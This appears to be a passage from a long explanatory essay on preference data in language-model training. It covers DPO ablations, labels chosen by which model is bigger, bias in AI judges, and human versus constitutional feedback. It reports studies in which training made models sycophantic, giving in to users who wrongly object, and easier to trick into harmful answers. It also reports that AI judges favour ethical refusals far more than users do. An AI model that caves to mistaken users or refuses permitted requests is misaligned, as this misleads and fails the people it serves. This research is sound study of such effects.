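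More comparisons over time can show that someone's priorities have changed, but they can't settle whether an assistant should follow the earlier or later priorities. A critique might help by giving the reason for the change, if the person knows it. It could also correct a false belief more easily than any amount of behaviour could. For example, the driver who took the long route could say that they had never heard of the shortcut, which might not become clear however often they repeated the journey.

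## Experiments that take preference labels out of training

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. If comparisons add something to demonstrations, a model trained without them should perform worse. But a comparison has several parts, and removing each one tests something different. Suppose the teacher in the cancer example has read replies A and B and picked A.

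| What the developer removes | What the model trains on | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| The human judge | Both replies, with a label from an AI judge or a rule | Does a person have to supply the label? |
| The order within the pair | Both replies with B as the winner, or two equally good replies | Does it matter which reply wins? |
| The rejected reply | Reply A alone, through SFT | Does the contrast with B add anything to imitating A? |
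| Everything except demonstrations | Replies that teachers wrote without comparing any | Could the developer have skipped comparisons altogether? |

SFT on preferred replies differs from SFT on demonstrations because the teacher chose the preferred replies over others, so her judgement still affects the model. PARED and Self-Rewarding PPO trained on demonstrations alone, although some of those demonstrations came from models that had already learned from preferences.

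### Two early ablations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method. The agent first imitated an expert, then trained on a reward model learned from both the demonstrations and comparisons of clips. This beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. The demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But many of the comparisons came from a simulated judge that used the game's score, and a year later D-REX produced useful rankings of Atari playthroughs just by adding noise. The benefit of comparisons in these games therefore didn't depend on human judgement.

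The best-known early ablation with language models comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then had contractors rank four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts and used the rankings for RLHF. Raters preferred the RLHF models to models of the same size trained only on demonstrations. They even preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the rankings took a lot of extra work, and the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if the contractors had spent those hours on more demonstrations.

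Developers have since handed much of this work to models. In Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, language models write the replies and GPT-4o scores them. DPO then trains the model on pairs of replies, each with a high-scoring reply and a lower-scoring one. Once a model supplies the labels, a developer can ask whether training needs a judge at all.

### Weak replies that improve a stronger model

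In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first compared training with and without the rejected replies. They took UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with preferred and rejected AI replies, and kept only replies from models weaker than the two Llama models they wanted to train. They trained each Llama model with SFT on the preferred replies alone and, separately, with DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

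| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred replies | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Unsurprisingly, a model gets worse by imitating weaker ones. But the same preferred replies improved both models when each was paired with a worse reply. The researchers propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two replies even if neither is better than what it could already write. They call this the *delta learning hypothesis*.

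They tested this with a quality they could count, the number of sections with bold headings in a reply. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per reply.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on replies with nine sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on replies with three sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on replies with two sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
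| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections against three | 6.1 |

The tied pairs made almost no difference, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, so the order within each pair mattered. The result also illustrates the complaint that comparisons carry too little information. No training reply in the successful run had more than three sections, but the model learned that more was better and turned nearly every word into a heading. Someone who prefers three sections to two probably doesn't want 81, but the labels didn't specify an upper limit.

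Another test used general quality instead of headings. Llama 3.1 8B and its smaller 3B relative each answered 50,000 prompts. The 8B model's average score started at 63.9. SFT on its own replies lowered it to 62.7, DPO that preferred its replies to the 3B model's raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but in the run that raised the score, the model had written every preferred reply itself.

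### Replacing the judge with model size

Geng and colleagues then simplified the Tülu 3 recipe. The original used about 271,000 prompts, replies from models with as many as 72 billion parameters, and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o's judgements. The simplified version used replies from only Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and replaced GPT-4o's judgements with a rule that always preferred the bigger model's reply.

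Both versions started from the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The original preference data raised this to 63.0 and the simplified data to 63.4. In one comparison, training the model to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to Llama 3.2 1B's raised its score on grade-school maths by 5.5 points, even though both Llama models were worse than it at these problems.

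The recipes differ in both who wrote the replies and who judged them, so the researchers also ran a comparison that changed only the labels. GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs and disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of them, but training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, close to the rule's 63.4. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score, 62.4 compared with 57.7 for the size rule.

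A short calculation shows why weak pairs can improve a strong model. Suppose a pair contains replies a and b, one from a larger model L and the other from a smaller model S. The odds that L wrote a are

(p_L(a)/p_S(a)) ÷ (p_L(b)/p_S(b))

These are Bradley–Terry odds for the reward

r(y) = ln(p_L(y)/p_S(y))

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the ideal result of DPO on such pairs is

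p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (p_L(y)/p_S(y))^(1/λ)

The reward has the same form as the one Zeng and colleagues derived from demonstrations, with the larger model as the demonstrator and the smaller one as the default. SFT would pull the model towards p_L. DPO instead starts from the model's own distribution, π₀, and multiplies it by a factor that reflects how L differs from S. If those differences are mostly improvements, a strong model can benefit from them without becoming more like L in other ways.

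Whether the differences are mostly improvements depends on the two models' errors. Geng and colleagues prove a result for logistic regression, where a model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on how closely the arrow points in the right direction. Training a student to prefer one teacher's answers to another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' arrows. A teacher with 70% accuracy has an arrow that reaches 0.59 of its length in the right direction, and one with 60% accuracy reaches 0.31. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.28 in the right direction, plus the difference between their errors. With many dimensions, that error is unlikely to line up with the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve it. The teachers in the proof are chosen at random,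 though, and two models from the same company may differ in ways that are consistently bad.

The contrast within a pair therefore contains information that a model misses if it only imitates the preferred reply, and that contrast doesn't have to come from a person. This weakens the case for human comparisons, but only for what the benchmarks measure, which is mostly knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions. A larger model in the same family is usually better at these, so model size is a good substitute for a judge's choice between replies. We have no similar reason to expect the larger model to be kinder to someone with cancer.

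The experiment also didn't replace any human labels, since Tülu 3's labels came from GPT-4o. People had influenced both versions indirectly, because the starting model had learned from replies that people and GPT-4o had written. Developers had also trained the small Qwen and Llama models on preferences before Geng and colleagues used them.

### How often the rule has to be right

The size rule can be much less accurate than its agreement with GPT-4o suggests. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the rule against known answers, using pairs of replies in which exactly one was right. The rule picked the right reply in 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs for information-search tasks, but in only about 66% for reasoning problems. Such pairs made up less than a quarter of the data, and in most of the others both replies were wrong. One pair of models, with seven and three billion parameters,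 gave no improvement.

Preference labels can even be deliberately wrong and still do no harm. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer 3,500 maths problems. They made four sets of pairs from its answers, one for each combination of a right or wrong preferred answer with a right or wrong rejected answer. They then trained a larger model on each set with DPO. The larger model's average maths score before this training was about 71.1%.

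All four sets improved the score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones helped most, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped. This seems to contradict Geng and colleagues' experiments, in which reversing the order made the model worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning, which can be better in an answer that ends with a mistake. If so, reversing the labels for the final answer doesn't reverse everything else the model could learn. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with maths text, whichever answer is preferred, but this is hard to tell without tied pairs like those in the heading experiment.

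A judge can still help by choosing which pairs to train on. Lee and colleagues had another model rate how well each step of the reasoning followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in these ratings did at least as well as training on all 16,500. The size rule labeled the pairs in both cases, so the judge improved the data without changing which response was preferred.

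### When the preferred replies are already good

In other experiments, the rejected reply mattered much less. Pan and colleagues started from the same SFT model as Tülu 3 and used a reward model to rank five replies to each prompt. They varied either the chosen or the rejected reply while holding the other fixed, then tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation that corrects for length. The model scored 12.7 before this training. The results below are for prompts from UltraFeedback.

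| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Score on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected reply moved the score by 2.9 points, while changing the preferred reply moved it by 10.7. In a stricter test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred replies identical and only widened the gap in quality, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

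Pan and colleagues also removed the fixed rejected replies. DPO with the best replies as winners and the model's latest replies as losers scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the best replies alone. On a second set of prompts, DPO scored 19.0 and SFT 18.7. They prove that this kind of DPO is close to SFT with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Swamy and colleagues found much the same for a simplified version of SPIN.

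These results are compatible with delta learning because the preferred replies differed in quality. Pan and colleagues' model could improve by imitating the best of five replies, while Geng and colleagues' models had already surpassed the replies they trained on. Geng and colleagues also found this pattern when they trained on replies from Qwen models of different sizes. SFT helped only if the Qwen model was stronger than the model being trained. DPO helped even when the Qwen model was weaker, and its gains levelled off once the preferred replies were about as good as the trained model's own.

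*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes the same effect in a full training pipeline. The model had already been through SFT on a large set of reasoning examples, and more SFT on replies from Qwen3-32B made it worse on every task. DPO on the same replies, each paired with a much weaker one from Qwen3-0.6B, made it better at maths and coding.

Pan and colleagues succeeded with SFT, but they still relied on comparisons, because a reward model had picked the best of the five replies. LIMA also relied on comparisons by using upvoted answers.

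When a task has only two possible answers, a demonstration is equivalent to a comparison, as Zeng and colleagues' account predicts, so the rejected answer can't add anything. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the small model GPT-2 to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. SFT trained it on the correct label, and DPO trained it to prefer the correct label to the incorrect one. The model was right 89.87% of the time after SFT, 89.46% after DPO, and 90.05% after SFT followed by DPO. Feng and Yang ran each method only once, so these differences may be chance. A reply to a patient has many alternatives, so it matters which one the comparison rules out.

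### What a rejected reply does during training

DPO can reduce its loss without making the preferred reply more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two replies, and that the easiest way to raise this ratio is often to make the rejected reply very unlikely.

Suppose a model initially gives the preferred reply, A, a probability of 40% and reply B 10%, a ratio of 4. Training could lower A to 20% and B to 0.1%. The ratio would rise to 200 and the loss would fall, but the model would write the preferred reply half as often. The probability of writing something else would rise from 50% to about 80%. The label gives no information about whether those other replies are good, and in the cancer example they could include the false promise.

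Cho and colleagues propose a version of DPO that limits how much the model can reduce the loss by suppressing the rejected reply. With a single pair, the loss is minimised only when the model always writes the preferred reply, so suppressing the rejected one is no longer enough. This also brings the method closer to imitation.

Training can also fail when the rejected reply is too good. When Geng and colleagues trained their model to prefer replies from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions, the model got worse. Both replies in each pair were much better than what the model could write, and both became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour. For other pairs of Qwen models, the benefit grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale,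 then levelled off.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the preferred and rejected replies at each stage of DPO training. They saved copies of a model throughout training and recorded the fully trained model's answers. For each copy, they calculated separately whether the push towards the preferred reply and the push away from the rejected one would make those answers more likely.

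On prompts like those in training, the preferred replies produced nearly all the movement towards the final answers. This was also true at first on related prompts from another dataset, where the push away from rejected replies worked against that movement. Later in training, the roles reversed. The researchers suggest that rejected replies slow learning early on and later help the model apply what it has learned to unfamiliar prompts. This could help explain why experiments disagree about the importance of rejected replies, since a test on familiar prompts or a short training run might miss the benefit. But the method measures movement towards whatever answers the model ended up writing, which aren't necessarily better.

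The rest of the training setup can also determine whether preference pairs help. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on Olmo 3's pairs. The model sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and a balancing mechanism spreads the tokens among them during training. DPO made the model less accurate than SFT had left it when this mechanism was on, but made its replies more helpful without harming its reasoning when the mechanism was off. The pairs could have seemed useless from the first run alone.

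### What else the larger model passes on

The size rule rewards everything that the larger model does more often than the smaller one, including things that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how easily a learner can exploit one such feature. If the larger model shows the feature in a share p_L of its replies and the smaller one in a share p_S, a learner that looks at nothing else can pick the preferred reply with accuracy

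½ + ½ · |p_L − p_S|

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the winner 80% of the time. More pairs from the same two models won't help, because they will have the same difference in bold text. With many different models, the one that uses more bold text will sometimes write the worse reply, so bold text becomes less useful as a shortcut.

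Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts in real pairs. The preferred reply was longer in about 82% of pairs from two Qwen models and 87% of pairs from two Gemma models. For maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell one pair of models apart perfectly.

They then used the same prompts to compare the size rule with a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked replies from many models. For a model with one billion parameters, the judged data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while size-rule data from five pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The judged data also improved all six other models they trained, while size-rule data from one larger and one smaller Qwen model improved three and made three worse.

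These results favour the size rule much less than Geng and colleagues' did. But the judged data also had replies from more models, so we can't tell from the difference what the judge contributed. Curci and colleagues tested the effect of this variety separately by drawing replies from nine models and preferring those from models with better benchmark scores. This did better than the average single pair for three of the four models they trained, but not as well as the judged data. The remaining gap could come from the judge or from other differences between the replies. Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment tests the labels more cleanly, and in it the judge made little difference to the average.

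The rule can also pass on behaviour that people would object to. In an appendix, Geng and colleagues report six safety tests of their models. The average score for resisting attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests was 90.1 before preference training, 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data, and 74.7 after training on the best-performing size-rule data. The bigger Qwen model used for that size-rule data was easier to trick than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1), so the rule marked the less safe model's responses as preferred. Training on pairs from the two smallest Qwen models, where the difference was smaller, left the score almost unchanged at 89.2.

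Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user objects. They gave the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object to its answers. They used 11 versions of the objection, including one that told the model it was wrong and should admit the mistake.

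| Training of Olmo 3 7B | How often it gave in |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on size-rule pairs only | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The replies were the same in the last two rows, so the labels alone explain why one model gave in about a third of the time and the other almost never did. DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and SFT on the preferred replies each raised the rate by less than half as much as the full data did. The SFT result suggests that the contrast between replies did more than imitation to teach the model to give in.

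Searching the dataset for pairs in which a model gave in would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact and none of them showed this behaviour. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

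The reward formula suggests why a small difference can matter. Suppose two otherwise identical models make false promises to patients, the larger in 2% of its replies and the smaller in 1%. Someone who reads a few dozen pairs probably won't notice the difference, but the reward for a false promise is ln 2, or about 0.7. If the model in training makes such promises 5% of the time, the ideal result of DPO raises this rate to about 10% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.1. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but it still raises the rate. A nurse comparing the replies would have rejected the false promises, and training on her labels would have lowered the rate.

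Blank and colleagues also replaced the Tülu 3 preference data with size-rule pairs. The official data had slightly reduced how often the model gave in, and the new pairs more than doubled it. Geng and colleagues had made the same kind of replacement with smaller Qwen models and found no loss on ability benchmarks. Together, these results suggest that replacing the judge can change how a model treats the people it talks to without lowering its scores on tests of ability. They don't show what human labels would have done, because the official labels came from an AI judge.

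### Testing the human judge directly

None of these experiments trains models in the same way on human labels and on their substitutes, then has people judge the results. To do that, a developer could start with an SFT model and collect pairs of replies from larger and smaller models. People, an AI judge and the size rule would each label the same pairs, and the developer would train one model on each set of labels. The developer could also train a fourth model on tied pairs to measure the effect of the training itself, and a fifth on the replies that people preferred to measure the effect of imitation. Only the labels would differ between the first three models, so any consistent difference in the results would have to come from the labels.

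This experiment would show what human labels contribute but not whether they are worth the time, since the AI judge and the rule require no human time. Suppose people have 100 hours, a careful comparison takes two minutes, and writing a good reply takes 15. They could make 3,000 comparisons or write 400 demonstrations. A fair test would give the models trained on substitute labels those 400 extra demonstrations. It should also include a model that learns a reward from the demonstrations, because SFT alone would leave some of their information unused.

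The choice of prompts matters as much as the labels. If people nearly always prefer the larger model's reply, all three sets of labels will be almost the same, and so will the trained models. The developer should therefore include plenty of questions on which people often disagree with the rule or with each other, such as whether to mention survival rates before a patient asks. People disagree less often about questions with checkable answers.

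Raters who hadn't written or labelled any of the training data would then compare the trained models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. About 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same rater or about the same prompt aren't fully independent. The developer would also need to record each rater's choices, because a win rate of 50% could mean that two models are equally good or that each one suits a different half of the raters.

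*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a preference pair can help one model and harm another, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment with several starting models.

If the size rule matched human labels on these questions too, it would be hard to argue that human comparisons capture values that contrasts made without human labels miss. If it matched them only on maths and coding, the earlier successes would be weak evidence about values. If the extra demonstrations did as well as the human labels, people would have been as useful writing demonstrations as comparing responses, at least in the hours they had.

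## Whether removing human judgement changes what the model is aligned to

Two models can get the same benchmark score even if their developers trained them towards different standards. The *alignment target* is the standard that a perfectly trained model would satisfy, given the feedback and the training method. No real model reaches its target, but comparing targets shows how replacing human raters with an AI judge or a rule would change the model even if training worked perfectly.

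### What a perfectly trained model would do

With unlimited demonstrations, the best possible result of SFT is

π(y | x) = p_demo(y | x)

so the model answers prompt x with reply y exactly as often as the demonstrators would. Its target is their behaviour, including their slips and habits.

RLHF and DPO both aim at

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward that best explains the preference labels, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. In the account given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback changes one thing, replacing the probability that a person prefers a reply with the probability that a model does. But that probability determines r, and r determines the target.

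| Source of the training signal | What determines the reward | What a perfectly trained model does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, through SFT | SFT has no reward | Writes each reply as often as the demonstrators do |
| Human comparisons | How often the raters prefer each reply | Moves from the starting model towards replies the raters approve of |
| AI comparisons | How often the judging model prefers each reply | Moves from the starting model towards replies the judging model approves of |
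| The rule that the bigger model's reply wins | How much more often the bigger model writes a reply than the smaller one does | Moves from the starting model towards whatever the bigger model does more often |

Suppose a patient asks the assistant whether her treatment is likely to work. One reply gives the odds candidly, and the other is reassuring but vague. People favour the candid reply 60% of the time, and an AI judge favours it 40% of the time. With β = 1, the candid reply scores 0.41 higher than the vague one under the human labels and 0.41 lower under the AI labels. If the starting model writes each reply half the time and λ = 0.1, a perfectly trained model gives the candid reply 98% of the time with the human labels and 2% with the AI labels, so a 20-point difference between the judges becomes a 96-point difference between the trained models.

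### Why more labels don't correct a biased judge

AI labels are cheap, so a developer might add a lot of them to a small set of human labels. With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels on the patient's question, the candid reply wins 600 of the human comparisons and 3,600 of the AI comparisons, or 42% of the total. Most of the people preferred the candid reply, but training on the pooled data would favour the vague one.

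Collecting ten times as many labels of both kinds would give 42% again. The margin of error would shrink from about 1 percentage point to 0.3, so the developer would only become more confident of the wrong answer. Adding AI labels alone would move the figure towards 40%. The candid reply would regain its majority only if the human labels outnumbered the AI labels. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given about 60%, with a margin of 3 points, so in this case the developer would have done better without the AI labels.

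*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. This understates human bias, since people share some biases, such as a liking for flattery. In the pooling example, though, bias means only a consistent departure from what human raters would choose.

### Measuring the bias with a small human sample

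In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use AI labels while correcting for their bias. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled. The developer can estimate the judge's bias from the difference between the human and AI labels on those pairs, then subtract it from the results on the much larger AI-labelled set.

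In the patient example, the AI judge favours the candid reply 40% of the time on both sets, and people favour it 60% of the time on the shared pairs. The corrected figure is

40% − (40% − 60%) = 60%

For DPO, Xia and colleagues make the same correction to the training loss L:

L(corrected) = L(AI labels, large set) − [L(AI labels, shared pairs) − L(human labels, shared pairs)]

If the replies in the shared pairs came from a different model, the method also reweights them to match the replies in the large set.

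How much the AI labels then help depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. Xia and colleagues prove that if the judge disagrees with people on a share ν of pairs, the error from having only n human labels shrinks roughly with √(ν/n) instead of √(1/n). With 4% disagreement, 1,000 human labels would reduce this part of the error about as much as 25,000 would without the judge. But if the judge's choice on a pair in the patient example gave no clue to the human choice on the same pair, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, worse than the 3 points from the human labels alone.

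To test the method, the researchers took existing preference datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the resulting replies beat the reference replies. On a human-labelled dialogue dataset, ordinary DPO on the mixture won 55.3% of the time. The corrected version won 67.1%, close to the 68.0% that DPO achieved with all the original labels.

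Random flips, however, are easy to correct. They would turn a 60% preference into 52%, which still favours the same reply, whereas the biased judge in the patient example reversed the preference. Xia and colleagues also tried a real judge, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but used a larger Qwen model in place of people. The two models agreed on about 62% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied every label. The mathematics is sound, but the method still needs to be tested with a real AI judge and real human labels. It also requires a human sample that covers the kinds of reply on which the judge is biased.

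The correction treats human choices as the truth that AI labels approximate. This assumption is disputed, and developers started replacing human choices well before anyone settled the question.

### From human labels to written principles

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known substitute for human judgement, in 2022. TDWI (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model writes a reply, critiques it against a list of written principles and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. In the second, the model writes pairs of replies, and an AI judge labels the one that fits the principles better. Reinforcement learning then uses these labels much as it would use human ones. The 2022 version still used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels only for harmlessness.

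*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in early tests of AI feedback, human raters found models trained on AI labels as good as those trained on human labels, or better. The method even worked when the judge and the model in training started out as the same model, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). However, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* cites findings that some of the improvement may come from using a much stronger model as the judge, and that AI feedback sometimes made replies more harmless but less correct.

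People judged the final replies in these tests, so the results are evidence that AI labels can produce a model people like. But the tests covered tasks such as summarisation and ordinary dialogue, where people and AI judges have little reason to disagree about values. An average over such tasks could easily miss a difference on a few contested questions.

### The case that a substitute moves the target

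One reason to keep human raters is that their ratings can approximate what "helpful" means, which is hard to specify formally (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). An AI judge with a list of principles has to fill in whatever the list leaves out. "Be honest and avoid needless distress" could support either answer to the patient's question, so the judge chooses between them based on its own leanings.

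A second reason is that human raters may have an authority that an AI judge lacks. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a possible role for raters as a kind of "mini-legislature", whose choices count because the raters represent the public. An AI judge that predicted their choices perfectly still wouldn't represent anyone, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. Coyne adds that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices, which is rarely the case with hired contractors.

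People who hold this view also expect ordinary benchmarks to miss the change. Tests of maths or coding have known answers, so they can't detect a shift on questions where the answer depends on values. For example, training on the bigger-model rule left ability scores intact but made one model much more likely to give in to mistaken users. Open-ended benchmarks often rely on AI judges, which can hide the change completely. In the patient example, an AI evaluator with the same leanings as the training judge would choose the vague assistant over the candid one 60% of the time, so the benchmark would show an improvement even though people would choose the vague one only 40% of the time.

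Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found a difference of this kind in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. Pasch separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because a request may be harmful, from technical refusals, in which it says it can't do the task. The table leaves out ties.

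| Type of reply | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The AI judges agreed closely with users about ordinary answers but were far more favourable to ethical refusals, a difference that an overall average would hide. After adjusting for length and for how closely the reply resembled the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more, so the AI judges didn't favour refusals in general. Pasch suggests that they favour ethical ones because their developers trained them to treat caution as good behaviour.

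A model trained on GPT-4o's labels would probably refuse more often than one trained on the users' choices. That would change what the model is aligned to, though not necessarily for the worse. The users wrote the prompts, and someone who wants help with a crime is a poor judge of whether the assistant should have given it. Pasch takes no position on which judgements were right.

Other studies suggest that the difference isn't limited to refusals. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a language model rated feedback written by teaching assistants or by the model. Compared with people, the model gave the teaching assistants' feedback lower scores and its own feedback higher scores. If a judge like this supplied the labels, training would push replies towards the judge's own way of writing.

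*Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that, when asked directly, AI models and people who work in AI both ranked fairness as the most important value for responsible AI, but a sample matched to the US census didn't. None of the models fully matched either group. The models' rankings also couldn't be predicted from their size, which is a further reason to doubt that the bigger-model rule applies to questions of value. The agreement with AI workers on fairness suggests that an AI judge may be a better substitute for the people who build these systems than for the people who use them.

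AI models seem able to recognise values in a text. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), an AI rater's judgements about which values a reply expressed tracked 3,060 human ratings. But the study told the human raters to ignore whether they agreed with the reply, so their ratings don't measure preference. A judge can recognise that one reply is more candid and still prefer the other.

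### The case that raters' choices were never the target

Those who are comfortable replacing human raters can argue that, in some projects, the raters were already substitutes for the researchers. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper that "we are aligning to our preferences". Coyne notes that they favoured contractors who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues likewise defined a good summary by their own judgement. If an AI judge predicts the researchers' choices better than contractors do, replacing the contractors brings training closer to its original target.

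In RLHF work from 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne interprets this as treating the workers as a source of evidence that the researchers didn't already have. An AI judge could replace the workers if its evidence were as good, which a developer can measure.

Even when raters appear to decide, other people have usually made many of the decisions already. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgements stand in for "human preferences" in training, while managers and clients often choose which values take priority. Coyne warns that a company can use raters to appear less responsible for its model's behaviour while keeping control of the results. It is harder for a company to distance itself in this way from a written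 document that has its name on it.

Raters may also have no settled preference to record, if Wu is right that people partly construct their preferences while answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) extends a similar argument to written principles and AI judges, since both ultimately depend on human judgements. A written principle still has the advantage that other people can read it and argue with it, whereas a preference label includes no reasons.

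Principles can also include conditions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct an AI model to behave. Many of them distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. Such a condition can be written in one sentence, such as "give survival rates if the patient asks for them". A model would need many comparisons to learn the same rule, some where the patient asks and some where she doesn't.

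The same survey shows how hard it would be to write principles that everyone accepts. Truthfulness was the most popular request, but only 49% of people mentioned it, and no other value reached 25%. People also disagreed about what truthfulness meant, with some wanting the consensus of experts and others wanting knowledge even if it was unpopular. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers giving brief answers, so the percentages reflect what came to mind more than what people would insist on. Still, a single list of principles has to favour some of these views over others, as a single reward model does.

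*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely written criteria match people's choices. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a series of contested prompts. They then rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, and could add their own. In a follow-up with 140 of the prompts and 982 people, many of whom had taken part before, the researchers scored new replies against the criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking for about 75% of pairs.

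Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because individuals disagree and no single score can match them all. But the crowd's ranking averages out much of that disagreement, and the criteria still misordered a quarter of the pairs. Those criteria were written separately for each prompt, whereas a general constitution has to cover every prompt and so would presumably leave more for the judge to decide.

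Shortening the list of criteria also involves choices. The researchers produced a second list with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context, while another wanted no religious commentary. The short list kept a neutral tone and dropped the Islamic context. Anyone can see this omission by comparing the two lists, which is the kind of inspection that supporters of written principles have in mind.

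### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

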